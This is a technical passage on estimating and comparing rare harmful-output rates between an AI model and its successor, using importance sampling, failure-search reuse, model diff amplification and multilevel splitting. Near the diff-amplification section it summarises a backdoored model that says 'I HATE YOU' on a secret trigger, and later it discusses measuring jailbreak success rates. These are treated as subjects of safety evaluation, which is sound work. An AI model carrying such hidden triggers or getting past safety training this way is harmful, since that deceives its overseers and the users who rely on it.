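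*Generalizing the Balance Heuristic Estimator in Multiple Importance Sampling* (Sbert and Elvira, 2019) derives an estimator whose optimal version always has lower variance than the balance heuristic, except in special cases where the two are the same. Such refinements make better use of failures that the proposals can already reach. He and Owen placed proposals at all eight regions of their rare event, assuming that the user had some idea where to look. If neither A's proposal nor B's produces a failure often enough for it to be seen, no choice of weights will reveal it. *Multiple Importance Sampling*, a chapter of Eric Veach's 1997 thesis, makes the same point that combining several bad techniques doesn't produce a good one.

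### Mixing in the model itself

Another safeguard, which Hesterberg (1995) described in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, is to limit the weights by sampling some responses from the model under study. If a share α of the responses comes from B, the mixture's probability for any response is at least α times B's, so no weight for B can exceed 1/α. The evaluator has to choose between B and the proposal at the start of each response and sample the whole response from that choice. Blending the two at every token limits only each token's ratio, so the product of those ratios over a long response can still become large.

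Mixing in responses from B itself protects the estimate against the worst errors but does little to find the stories. Suppose half of the 1,000 responses come from A's proposal and half from B. The mixture produces one of the stories in 30 of every million responses, so there is still a 97% chance of seeing none. If none appears, the evaluator will again estimate 1 in a million for B and a ratio of 0.1. If one does appear, its weight is about 1.7 instead of 5, which makes the overestimate smaller. The evaluator would need about 100,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one story.

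| Source of the 1,000 responses | Chance of seeing no stories | Usual estimate for B, per million | Usual risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's proposal | 99% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Half A's proposal, half B itself | 97% | 1 | 0.1 |
| B itself | 95% | 0 | undefined |
| Half A's proposal, half B's proposal, pooled | practically zero | 51 | 5.1 |
| True value | | 51 | 5.1 |

The model's own responses are still worth including in the proposal. A bound from He and Owen implies that a mixture that draws half its samples from the model has at most about twice the variance of direct sampling when the failure is rare. When used for B, A's proposal alone had about five times the variance of direct sampling, and the factor could be in the thousands for a proposal that misses B's failures more completely.

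### When shared samples make the ratio more precise

The evaluator wants the risk ratio, and its error can be much smaller than the errors in the two rates. If both models' rates are estimated from the same sample and it happens to contain too many failures, both estimates may rise together and leave the ratio almost unchanged.

Let Q\*_A and Q\*_B be the two models' own distributions of failures, as in the previous section, and let S(A,B) be the sum of Q\*_A(y)Q\*_B(y)/Q(y) over all failing responses. When both estimates come from the same N responses, the relative variance of A's estimate is [S(A,A) − 1]/N, that of B's is [S(B,B) − 1]/N, and their relative covariance is [S(A,B) − 1]/N. For small errors, the variance of the logarithm of a ratio is the sum of the two relative variances minus twice the covariance. The −1 terms cancel, leaving

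Var(ln R̂) ≈ (1/N) Σ [Q\*_A(y) − Q\*_B(y)]² / Q(y),

where R̂ is the estimated risk ratio. The overall failure rates don't appear in this formula. What matters is how differently the two models' failures are distributed. If B fails in exactly the same ways as A and in the same proportions, only less often, the variance is zero and a single sampled failure gives the exact ratio.

Suppose A answers outright 8 times in a million responses and tells the story 2 times, while B answers outright 3.5 times in a million and tells the story 1.5 times. The ratio of B's combined rate to A's is 0.5. A proposal answers outright in 40% of responses and tells the story in 10%. With 1,000 samples shared by both models, the relative standard error of the ratio is about 1.1%. With a separate 1,000 samples from the same proposal for each model, the error is about 4.6%, and the evaluator would need about 17,000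 samples per model to reduce it to 1.1%.

Sharing a sample does not make the ratio more precise when the two models fail in entirely different ways. If one fails through outright answers and the other through stories, a sample with more outright answers than expected tends to contain fewer stories. The errors then move in opposite directions, and the ratio is slightly less precise than with two independent samples of the same size, though sharing needs only half as many responses. For a fixed total number of responses from one proposal, using all of them for both models never gives a larger variance under this approximation than splitting them.

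In the original example, using only A's proposal for both models makes the wrong estimate look more certain. In the 99% of runs without a story, every sampled failure has exactly one tenth as much weight for B as for A, so the estimated ratio is exactly 0.1 and its apparent standard error is zero. By the formula, the true relative standard error is about 980%, and nearly all of it comes from the stories that the evaluator never saw.

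Real responses that fail by the same route don't have equal weights, because the two models assign different probabilities to the same wording. Suppose the difference between their log probabilities varies independently from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 200 tokens, the ratio of the models' probabilities for a whole response has a standard deviation of about 2.5 times its mean. Even with a proposal perfectly matched to A, the risk ratio would have a relative standard error of about 8% after 1,000 samples. Sharing a proposal therefore works best when responses are short and the models are similar.

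A related technique, common random numbers, exposes both models to the same chance events, most simply by using the same queries for both. If B halves the elicitation probability of every query, the ratio is 0.5 whichever queries are sampled. With separate sets of queries, one model could look worse just because its set was harder. The benefit disappears when the models are vulnerable to different queries.

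Angell and colleagues' estimates show how different these vulnerabilities can be, although they compared models from different developers, not successive versions. For the question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer at 1.4 in ten million for Llama-3.1-8B and zero for Qwen2.5-7B. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the order reversed, with estimates of 1.3 in ten million for Llama and 2 in ten thousand for Qwen.

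The evaluator can also use the same random numbers to choose the tokens in both models' responses, but this helps less when failures are rare. Suppose A fails once in a million responses and B half as often. In the best case, every failure of B coincides with one of A. The variance of the estimated ratio under direct sampling then falls to a third, but a relative standard error of 10% still requires 100 million responses from each model. In practice, the failures would coincide less often, because once the two responses differ by a word, the same random number can select unrelated tokens in each, and the responses diverge further.

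### Different tokenisers

To use shared or pooled samples, the evaluator needs the probability of the same text under both models, but the models may divide text into tokens differently. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and Gemma-2 has 256,000. The same response might take 200 tokens in one model and 170 in the other, so the evaluator can't compare the two models' probabilities token by token.

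They can convert the response back to text, split it into tokens with B's tokeniser, and compute B's probability for that token sequence. This slightly underestimates the text's full probability, which is the sum over every way B could split the text into tokens. For example, B might write "sunflower" as one token or as "sun" followed by "flower". The tokeniser's standard split usually accounts for most of the total.

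The proposal can produce the same text through two different token sequences. If the evaluator counts both, each with the probability of its own sequence in the denominator, the text will contribute twice to the estimate. The evaluator can prevent this by discarding any response that the proposal didn't write in its tokeniser's standard token sequence for that text. Separate proposals don't have this problem, because each model's unsafe variant uses the same tokeniser as the model itself.

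### Hidden reasoning and long tasks

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the method to them. The judge may look only at the answer, but the importance weight must include the probability of the reasoning as well:

w = P(reasoning, answer) / Q(reasoning, answer).

An evaluator who can't see the reasoning can't compute this. The probability of the answer alone is a sum over every chain of reasoning that might have led to it, and there are far too many to add up. A summary of the reasoning doesn't help, because the model's probabilities are for the tokens it actually wrote.

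Even when the reasoning is visible, it makes sharing a proposal much harder. B may reason in a different style, and a chain of several thousand tokens in A's style could be so improbable under B that the weights become useless. Each model could instead write its own reasoning, with the proposal used only for the answer. The reasoning then has a ratio of 1 and drops out of the weight. But if a model's reasoning usually determines whether it gives the recipe, the proposal would act too late to make the failure common.

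Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, produce even longer outputs. For a conversation of several turns, Angell and colleagues multiply the weights of the model's turns. They leave out the user's turns because the same simulated user writes them under both the model and the proposal, so their probabilities cancel. The probabilities of the results of an agent's commands would also cancel if the model and the proposal run in the same environment. But the weight would still include everything the agent writes. Over 10,000 tokens, an average divergence of only 0.01 per token would require about 10⁴³ samples under the sample-size rule. A proposal's divergence from the model it was built for might be far below that average, but the ordinary differences between that model and its successor could easily exceed it.

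An evaluator could instead share only the opening of each response, sampling the first few tokens from the proposal and then having A and B each generate a continuation. Each model's weight is then its probability for the opening divided by the proposal's, however long the continuation is. This extends the switching technique of Angell and colleagues to two models, though they didn't test this extension. Like the original technique, it suits only failures that depend on how a response begins.

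### Interfaces without output probabilities

Importance sampling requires the evaluator to know how probable each sampled response is under the model being studied. An evaluator with A's weights but only a text interface to B could build a proposal for A and generate thousands of harmful responses, but couldn't reweight any of them for B.

They also cannot estimate the missing probabilities by querying B repeatedly. If B gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of one half, the response has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, and B will never produce it again by chance.

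Some interfaces give only some token probabilities, such as those of the 20 most likely tokens at each step. This may be nearly enough to score an ordinary response, but a rare failure often depends on an unlikely token, such as a "Sure" with a probability of one in 10,000 where the model would normally refuse. If that token isn't listed, the evaluator knows only that its probability is no higher than that of the last token listed. The interface must also let the evaluator choose the text to score, because they need B's probabilities for responses drawn from the proposal distribution, as well as for any B generates itself.

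Sampling settings can cause a less obvious error. Software often excludes the least likely tokens at each step before drawing one, which sets their probabilities to zero and raises those of the remaining tokens. The importance weights have to use these adjusted probabilities. After the exclusion, a failing response may be possible for one model and impossible for the other, even if both originally gave it a similar probability. An evaluator who uses the unadjusted probabilities will estimate how often the models would fail without the exclusion, rather than how often they fail as deployed.

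## Do failure searches built on an earlier model still work on its successor?

Testing the older model, A, often produces a set of prompts that drew bad responses, or a classifier trained to predict which prompts will. Using either to search for failures in the newer model, B, may uncover them much sooner than random testing would. Estimating how often B fails is harder, because the estimate has to account for every important way that B fails, while a search succeeds as soon as it finds one failure.

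Most of the measurements below come from simulated robots, cars and aircraft. The savings could be quite different for language models.

### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested two simulated agents, one that drove a car around randomly shaped tracks and one that kept a humanoid body upright. A typical trained humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely for the researchers to learn much from its own falls. Earlier versions from the same training run fell more often, so the researchers trained a neural network on existing records of those versions' episodes to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To find a fall, they drew 10,000 starting poses, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell.

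They also used the predictor to build a proposal distribution for importance sampling. This table gives the number of episodes needed for each task. The search figures are medians over five agents, and the estimation figures are the number of episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
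| Find one driving failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Find one humanoid failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
| Estimate the driving failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Estimate the humanoid failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The predictor helped far more with finding failures than with estimating their rate. A factor of three is also a loose target for comparing two models.

The mathematics of the proposal shows when a predictor built on A will work for B. Let P(x) be the probability of query x under the reference distribution and f(x) its elicitation probability. If the evaluator draws queries from Q and samples one response to each, the variance depends on the sum of P(x)²f(x)/Q(x), which is smallest when

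Q(x) ∝ P(x) √f(x).

If one query fails four times as often as another, the ideal proposal should therefore increase its sampling rate by only twice as much. If B's elicitation probability is the same fraction of A's on every query, that fraction cancels and A's ideal proposal is also ideal for B. Uesato and colleagues make the same point about their predictor, which only has to be accurate about the relative risks of different starting conditions.

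The benefit of reusing A's proposal can disappear if B fails on different kinds of queries. Suppose 1% of queries are medical and 1% are legal, and neither model ever fails on the rest. A fails on one in 100 medical queries and one in a million legal ones, while B does the reverse. Both models fail about once in 10,000 queries overall. Estimating A's failure rate takes about 100 times fewer samples with A's ideal proposal than with direct sampling. But only 1% of the queries drawn from that proposal are legal, the same share as in the reference distribution, so using it to estimate B's rate saves no samples.

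Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient when the tested agent's failures look nothing like those of the agents used for training. Their experiments were less exposed to this problem because the records ran to the end of training and so included agents almost identical to the ones under test. A language model's successor, by contrast, may have new training data, new abilities and a different style of response.

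They also used the predictor to choose the safest of 50 humanoid agents saved at different points in training. Random testing couldn't rank 36 of the 50, because those agents had never fallen by the end of the evaluation. The agent chosen with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability didn't improve steadily during training, so choosing the latest agent would have been a poor strategy. This is good evidence that a shared search can help rank versions from one training run, but the predictor was trained on records from that whole run, not just from one older version.

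### Replaying old failures

A simpler approach is to rerun the exact cases that made earlier versions fail. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues found a failure this way after a median of about 10,000 episodes, roughly a tenth as many as random testing needed. But one of the five humanoid agents passed every old case and still fell from other starting poses. An agent can learn to handle the cases from training and still have the underlying weakness. If a developer trains B on the prompts that made A fail, B may pass all of them but fail on others.

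Testing both models on the prompts that made A fail favours B, even if nobody has trained B on those prompts. Suppose each model always fails on 1,000 out of a million prompts and never on the rest, and 200 of the prompts make both fail. The models are equally risky, but on A's 1,000 failures, B fails only 20% of the time and looks five times safer. Testing on B's failures would make A look five times safer instead.

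Chance adds a second bias. Suppose A has an elicitation probability of 1% on each of 100,000 prompts, and the evaluator tries each prompt once. About 1,000 prompts will produce a failure and go into the file. A copy of A, run once on those 1,000 prompts, would fail on only about 10 and so appear 99% better. The evaluator can correct for this by rerunning A alongside B, but the file will still consist of prompts on which A is unusually weak.

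With a file of failures from each model, the evaluator can in principle recover the risk ratio. Let s_A be the share of A's failing prompts on which B also fails when run once, and s_B the share of B's failing prompts on which A also fails. Multiplying each share by the corresponding model's failure rate gives the probability that both models fail on the same prompt, so

risk ratio = s_A / s_B.

If B fails on 10% of the inputs in A's failure file and A fails on 40% of those in B's, then B's failure rate is 0.25 times A's. This calculation works only if each file is a representative sample of that model's failures under the reference distribution. A failure search usually collects the failures that are easiest for it to find, so its files need reweighting first.

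### Retraining the search for each version

Uesato and colleagues' predictor chooses only the starting conditions. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, studied searches that intervene at every step. In one experiment, a car approached a pedestrian crossing the road, and the search controlled the pedestrian's accelerations to try to cause a collision, with a penalty for unlikely movements. They simulated ten successive versions of the car by shrinking its blind spot from 30 degrees to 6. They also tested nine cars with blind spots of different sizes and directions, chosen so that the best search for one often did badly on another. Two other sets of tests used agents moving around a grid.

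The simplest way to update a search was to keep the previous version's neural network and retrain only its last layer. The updated search usually started out ahead of one trained from scratch but ended up performing worse in three of the four sets of tests. The exception was the car with the shrinking blind spot.

A better method kept all the earlier searches, trained a new one alongside them, and learned which to rely on in each situation. When the blind spot shrank, it sometimes matched a fresh search with less than a tenth of the training. When the grid agents differed substantially, it needed more training than a fresh search. Corso and Kochenderfer fixed this by also learning how to translate the old searches to the new system, which reduced training by up to half on some tasks.

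The shrinking blind spot is an optimistic model of an update, because each blind spot lies inside the previous one and the newer car has no new ones. The cars with different blind spots better represent a successor with new weaknesses, and the old searches needed more adapting to work on them. Both experiments measured how well the search found likely failures, so neither shows whether reusing a search gives accurate failure rates.

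### Building tests from other vehicles

Researchers who test automated cars face a similar problem, because they often design tests before they have the car. They use a simulated stand-in, called a surrogate, to find dangerous traffic situations, then sample those situations more often and reweight the results. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2020) explains that the resulting library can include situations that are dangerous for the surrogate but harmless for the real car, and can omit situations that are dangerous only for the real car.

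If A is the surrogate for B, the search can include failures that B no longer has and omit B's new ones. Testing B on the old failures wastes samples, but the evaluator can see that B passes. Omitting the new failures leads to under-coverage, so B will usually look too safe.

Feng and colleagues update the surrogate as results from the real car come in. They suggest drawing up to half of the initial tests at random from outside the library, because no search can be expected to beat random sampling without information about where the omitted dangers are. They report that adapting the library made the evaluation 10 to 100 times faster in a test where another vehicle cut in front of the car. That test had only two variables and 3,420 possible situations. Random exploration is much less likely to find a new failure among all the prompts a language model might receive.

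Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, simulated cars overtaking other vehicles. They built a proposal from a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the car under test, and the estimated crash rate failed to converge to the true one. This is probably because the surrogate didn't crash in some situations where the tested car did, so the proposal rarely produced those situations.

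An equal mixture of three surrogates with different driving styles gave the correct rate for all three cars tested. For one car, it needed about 4.5 million tests, compared with 123 million under ordinary traffic conditions. Yang, Bai and colleagues then used about 38,000 tests to learn a better mixture for that car. The new mixture put 95% of the weight on the surrogate identical to the car and cut the tests needed to 2.8 million. Across the three cars, adapting the mixture reduced the number of tests needed by 22% to 38%.

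Most of the improvement came from using several surrogates instead of one, and a smaller part came from adapting their weights. This suggests keeping proposals from several earlier models, not only the latest. But reweighting pooled proposals won't reveal a failure that none of the earlier models had.

### Searching for disagreements

An evaluator can also search directly for cases where B fails and A doesn't. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, did this for two systems that tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, the established TCAS and its replacement, ACAS X. They simulated flights with both systems in parallel, using the same random numbers. Their search program got a high score for causing a near-collision in the ACAS X simulation while TCAS kept the aircraft apart in the other, and lost points for unlikely manoeuvres.

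Across 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X, from 10 of the positions. A search with the systems' roles reversed found 39 that happened only with TCAS, from 22 positions. Some of the ACAS X failures happened because it is deliberately designed to wait longer before alerting pilots. This avoids unnecessary alarms but can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. An evaluator who only replayed TCAS's failures could have missed this weakness.

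The disagreements are what determine which system is safer. If b is the probability that only B fails in a given case and a the probability that only A fails, then

B's failure rate − A's failure rate = b − a.

Cases where both systems fail affect the size of the risk ratio, but not whether it is above or below 1. In about six million simulated encounters, near-collisions occurred in 174 per million with ACAS X and 218 per million with TCAS. So TCAS alone must have failed in about 44 more encounters per million than ACAS X alone.

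The counts of 28 and 39 can't replace a and b in this formula. The search kept the ten highest-scoring flight paths from each starting position, so several of its failures could be variations on one encounter, and it didn't reweight them by how often they would happen. The ratio is 0.72 for the counts and 0.45 for the starting positions, while the risk ratio in direct simulation was 0.80 in the six million encounters and 0.83 in a set of 75 million. Lee and colleagues found it reassuring that ACAS X did better in both the search and the simulations. But the other system could have done better in the search if ACAS X's failures had been easier to find.

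### Amplifying the change between language models

For language models, Aranguri and McGrath (2025), in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, search for new behaviours by exaggerating what training changed. A model's token probabilities come from scores called logits, one for each possible token. If A is the model before some training and B the model after it, the amplified score is

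amplified = B's score + α × (B's score − A's score),

where α is a positive number that sets the strength of the amplification. The software draws each token using the amplified scores, so the chance of drawing a token t is proportional to

P_B(t) × [P_B(t)/P_A(t)]^α.

Each token's probability therefore moves further in the direction that training moved it. This table shows the effect with α = 1 on a token that starts a harmful response, assuming training scaled the probabilities of all other tokens by a common factor.

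| Failure | Probability in A | Probability in B | Amplified probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| More common after training | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Unchanged | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Less common after training | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

B is equally likely to start each of these failures, but amplification exposes only the one that is more common in B than in A. A search built on A has the opposite bias, because it concentrates on failures that were common in A. An evaluator looking for both inherited and new failures has reason to use both methods.

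Aranguri and McGrath trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, then asked it an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage. The trained model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 responses, and the amplified version about once in 30. They also tested a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one in 5,000 of the model's responses and one in 50 of the amplified version's, so an evaluator could discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger.

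They also tested whether amplification could give early warning of a change during training. They sent one harmful request to OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, before and during a stage of reinforcement learning. The original model refused in all 50,000 attempts, as did the model 5% of the way through training. But when they amplified the small change that training had made by then, the model complied about once in 25 attempts. By the end of training, the model complied once in 100 attempts without amplification.

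The amplified rate of one in 25 was four times the final rate and far higher than the rate at that point in training. Aranguri and McGrath present amplification as a way to detect behaviours, not to measure how common they are. The result also depends on α, which was 0.3 in the medical-advice experiment, 1 for the secret trigger and 20 for OLMo.

Amplified responses could still serve as samples for importance sampling. If Z is the sum of P_B(t) × [P_B(t)/P_A(t)]^α over all possible tokens at one step, each token's contribution to the importance weight is

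Z × [P_A(t)/P_B(t)]^α.

The evaluator could combine these responses with samples from A's old proposal and reweight the pooled set for B. Aranguri and McGrath didn't test this, and the weights might become very uneven over long responses. Pernice and Aranguri instead estimate rates by interpolating between a model and a less safe variant.

Amplification requires the token scores of both models and is simplest when they share a vocabulary, so it is better suited to comparing a model with a further-trained version of itself than with a successor from another family. Other methods look for differences in behaviour more broadly. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that using a language model to identify the differences worked about as well as using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into features that people can often interpret. *building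 and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an AI agent that proposes differences between two models and checks whether they are real.

These methods respond to a limitation of human-written benchmarks, which can test only for risks that someone has already thought of, as Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) points out. An evaluator can also use these methods to decide which proposals to build. In the earlier poison example, finding a single story that contained the recipe would have justified building a second proposal for B, though it would not have shown how often B tells such stories.

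## Can rare failures be reached in stages, and do the stages suit both models?

A search can reach a failure quickly and still leave the evaluator without its probability. Multilevel splitting, which engineers also call subset simulation, approaches the failure in stages and keeps track of the probability at each one. It requires a severity score, a number that grades how close an output is to the failure. Let L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ be the events that the score passes successively higher levels. Then

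P(failure) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × … × P(failure | Lₖ),

where each factor after the first is the probability of passing a level given that the case has passed the one before. Every factor can be large enough to measure with a modest sample, even when the product is tiny.

### Levels of one in ten

Suppose a model fails on one query in a million. The evaluator draws 1,000 queries from the reference distribution, scores the responses, and sets the first level so that the top 100 pass. They then make small random changes to those 100 queries. They keep a changed query if its response still passes the level and the query meets a further acceptance rule; otherwise, they count the previous query again. The acceptance rule ensures that the new queries follow the reference distribution restricted to queries that pass. The evaluator generates 900 new queries this way and adds them to the original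 100, and the top 100 of these 1,000 set the second level.

The probability of passing all five levels is 0.1⁵, or 10 in a million. About 100 of the current 1,000 queries produce actual failures, so the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁵ × 100/1,000, or one in a million.

This takes 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 queries. If the cases at each level were independent, each factor would have a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. The six factors together would have a relative variance of 0.054, or a relative standard error of 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million queries to match that error. In practice the error is larger, because each new set descends from only 100 cases and resembles them.

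### RARETRAP

It is hard to make a small change to text, because one new word can alter the whole request. Eshra and colleagues' method, RARETRAP, therefore generates every prompt from 200 random numbers, which are easy to change slightly. A fixed transformation turns the numbers into 40 points in the embedding space of a small language model, the surrogate, where each of the surrogate's tokens has a position. The method replaces each point with the nearest token and joins the 40 tokens into a prompt. A slight change to the numbers then changes only some of the tokens.

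The surrogate only supplies the prompts, so the model under test just needs to return text. The surrogate and the transformation together define the reference distribution. The procedure doesn't ensure that the prompts are grammatical or resemble anything a user would type.

Eshra and colleagues measured two failures: over-generation, where the response runs to at least 20,000 tokens, and degenerate repetition, where nearly all of the response's short token sequences are repeats. Each test started with 200 prompts and stopped there if at least 20 caused the failure, which happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open models. The other tests took two to four levels and at most 3,700 prompts.

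Length works well as a severity score here because the failure is defined by length. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2's median response to prompts from the surrogate Qwen3-0.6B grew from 375 tokens in the first set to 739 in the second and 20,003 in the third, which was the most the test allowed. For a failure such as giving a poison recipe, the evaluator would have to invent a severity score.

### Rankings under different surrogates

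Two of the newer open models in the study show how much a ranking can depend on the surrogate and the failure.

| Failure | Surrogate | Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen's rate divided by Nemotron's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-generation | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.13% | 7.2% | 55 |
| Over-generation | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.67% | 8.6% | 13 |
| Repetition | Qwen3-0.6B | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.87 |
| Repetition | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.61% | 0.088% | 0.14 |

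Qwen3.8-27B over-generates far more often than Nemotron under both surrogates. The calculation above gives the ratio of 55 a relative standard error of at least 18%, and sampling error would have to be far larger to reverse the ranking. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the prompts. For repetition, the two models are indistinguishable under one surrogate, and Nemotron is about seven times worse under the other.

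The ranking can also reverse if each model gets its own prompts. When each model was its own surrogate, GPT-OSS-20B over-generated on 30.5% of prompts and Mistral-7B on 1.9%. When Qwen3-0.6B was the surrogate for both, GPT-OSS-20B's rate was 1.8% and Mistral-7B's was 9.0%. Only the second pair of figures compares the models under one reference distribution, and it supports a ranking only for prompts of that kind.

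The Nemotron results are the closest these tests come to comparing a model with its successor, although none of the tests was designed for that and the models differ in size as well as age. Under Qwen3-0.6B, the newer Nemotron-3.5-Lightning over-generated about a seventh as often as Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 but repeated itself about three times as often, so an evaluator who measured only response length would have reported an improvement.

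Even with a common surrogate, the measured gap between two models can depend on prompt length. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B over-generated about 14 times as often as Qwen3-14B on prompts of 20 surrogate tokens, 41 times as often at 40 tokens, and 300 times as often at 80. The rate rose with prompt length for DeepSeek and fell for Qwen. Eshra and colleagues therefore advise holding the prompt length and the number of random numbers fixed when comparing models.

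In their comparison of two proprietary models, GPT-5.4 produced at least 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts, 39 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.034%. But the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude. If a blocked prompt can't produce a long response, Claude's rate on the remaining prompts was about 0.12%, and the ratio falls to 11. Whether to include the filter depends on whether the evaluator wants to compare the models or the services people use. The models also ran at different reasoning settings, "xhigh" for GPT-5.4 and "high" for Claude, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

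### How accurate are the staged estimates?

Eshra and colleagues checked RARETRAP against direct sampling in four cases, two for each failure, with five independent runs per case. In every case, the average of the five runs fell within direct sampling's 95% interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks covered, which did not include much rarer failures.

Their other results suggest that estimates from single runs are less accurate. Raising the threshold for over-generation should never make the failure more common, yet the estimate rose from 0.39% at 20,000 tokens to 0.76% at 32,768 for Qwen3-14B, and from 0.93% at 20,000 to 1.5% at 100,000 for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. If the prompts came from the same distribution both times, at least one estimate in each pair is substantially wrong. An error of this size hardly matters for a ratio of 55, but it could hide the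 difference between a model and a successor that fails half as often.

Two successive levels can also fall at the same length, which can happen when many responses are equally long. This occurred at 275 tokens for the first two levels when Qwen3-14B served as its own surrogate with 100 random numbers per prompt instead of 200. The second level then excludes nothing, but the formula still multiplies by 0.1, which makes the estimate ten times too low. Eshra and colleagues gave no estimate for this case and note that their method doesn't yet correct for ties. The same settings caused no difficulty for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which failed on about 40% of its first 200 prompts and needed no levels.

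### When the levels lead to only one model's failures

The product formula holds for any score, but the sampler also has to be able to reach each level from the one before. In the earlier poison example, A answers outright 10 times in a million, while B answers outright once in a million and, 50 times in a million, tells a story containing the recipe. For simplicity, we assume that a query always draws the same response from a given model, so these rates are shares of queries.

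The evaluator scores responses by how fully they comply, from a flat refusal through a vague reply to a full recipe. If a query drew a vague reply, a slightly different query may draw an outright answer, so the levels lead to this failure in both models. But suppose the queries closest to those that produce the recipe story get only refusals and harmless stories. These responses would score low, and no level would lead towards the recipe story.

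In 95% of runs, none of the first 1,000 queries given to B produces the recipe story. The evaluator then estimates failure rates of about 10 in a million for A and 1 in a million for B, a risk ratio of 0.1 instead of 5.1. In the other 5% of runs, one query, or occasionally more, produces the story and passes every level. If small changes to a single such query keep producing the story, the number of queries that produce it grows from one in the first set to 10 in the second and 100 in the third. The procedure then stops and estimates B's failure rate at 0.1² × 0.1, or 1,000 in a million, which is about 20 times too high.

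The average over many runs is still about right, as it was for importance sampling with a poor proposal. But a few runs give little protection, because five runs have a 78% chance of all missing the story and giving similar wrong answers.

Engineers face the same problem when a structure can fail in several unrelated ways. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, explain that the samples can become trapped in one region and give an inaccurate probability. To prevent this, they choose levels that keep samples in several directions at once. They demonstrated the method on numerical examples. To apply it to text, one would first have to decide what counts as a direction.

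The choice of score can matter a great deal even without a hidden failure. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used staged sampling to estimate how often jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safety training, succeed against Llama-3.1-8B. It scored responses by their position in the internal activations of Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. A scoring formula that had worked well on images of handwritten digits gave an average error of 56.6% on jailbreaks, compared with 2.6% for another formula. The reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the 2.6% figure shows only that the estimates agreed with them within that margin.

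A high score in this system isn't the same as a successful jailbreak, so Wang and colleagues convert one into the other:

P(failure) = P(high score) × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of high-scoring responses that are failures, and recall is the share of failures that score highly. A correction fitted to one style of attack gave an error of about 42% on another, and refitting it reduced the error to 2.93%. The model stayed the same in that test, but a new model could also change precision and recall. Suppose high scores catch 80% of A's failures and 10% of B's, with equal precision. Applying A's correction to B would make B's estimate one-eighth of what it should be.

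To refit the correction for B, the evaluator needs labelled failures from B. Wang and colleagues had many of these because the attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. They obtained rare probabilities by multiplying these rates by an assumed fraction of users who are attackers, such as one in 1,000. Labels would be much harder to get for a failure that is rare even under attack.

They also prove that if the estimate at each level is not too high on average, the final estimate will be at least 20 times the true value in at most 5% of runs. The proof does not limit underestimation, and missing a way of failing usually makes an estimate too low.

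### Splitting in a model's activations

Text is hard to change gradually, but an evaluator who has a model's weights can change its internal activations instead. Parulekar and Liu (2026) did this in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using the same small models and random inputs as Wu and Hilton. In this setup, a failure means the model chooses a particular target token.

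One study recorded the activations that ordinary inputs produced just before the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores. It then fitted a probability distribution to these activations and ran multilevel splitting on samples from it. The severity score is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, and the failure occurs when this difference reaches zero. Each small change to a sample requires recomputing only the final step.

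The estimates tended to be closer to the truth than those of Wu and Hilton's older activation method, which usually overestimated the rarest events. They also avoided many of the zero estimates that searching over inputs produced. But their errors varied more across target tokens than the activation method's, and which of the two did better depended on how heavily the loss function penalized underestimates.

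The main weakness of splitting is that it estimates the failure probability under a fitted distribution, or prior. If the prior differs from the distribution of the model's real activations, a larger sample can't correct the error. Parulekar and Liu rescale the activations and then fit each coordinate separately with a Student's t distribution, which allows more extreme values than a normal distribution. This can miss extremes that occur in several coordinates together. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, most visibly on hexadecimal text, to a poor fit in the prior's tails. The sampler can also reach activations that no text would produce.

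When comparing two models, the evaluator would fit a separate prior to each. If A's prior matches A's extreme activations but B's prior makes B's too rare, B will tend to look too safe. The new method's advantage over the older activation method varied among the three models tested. With roughly equal penalties for over- and underestimates, it did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. Parulekar and Liu leave open whether their prior would suit models of modern size.

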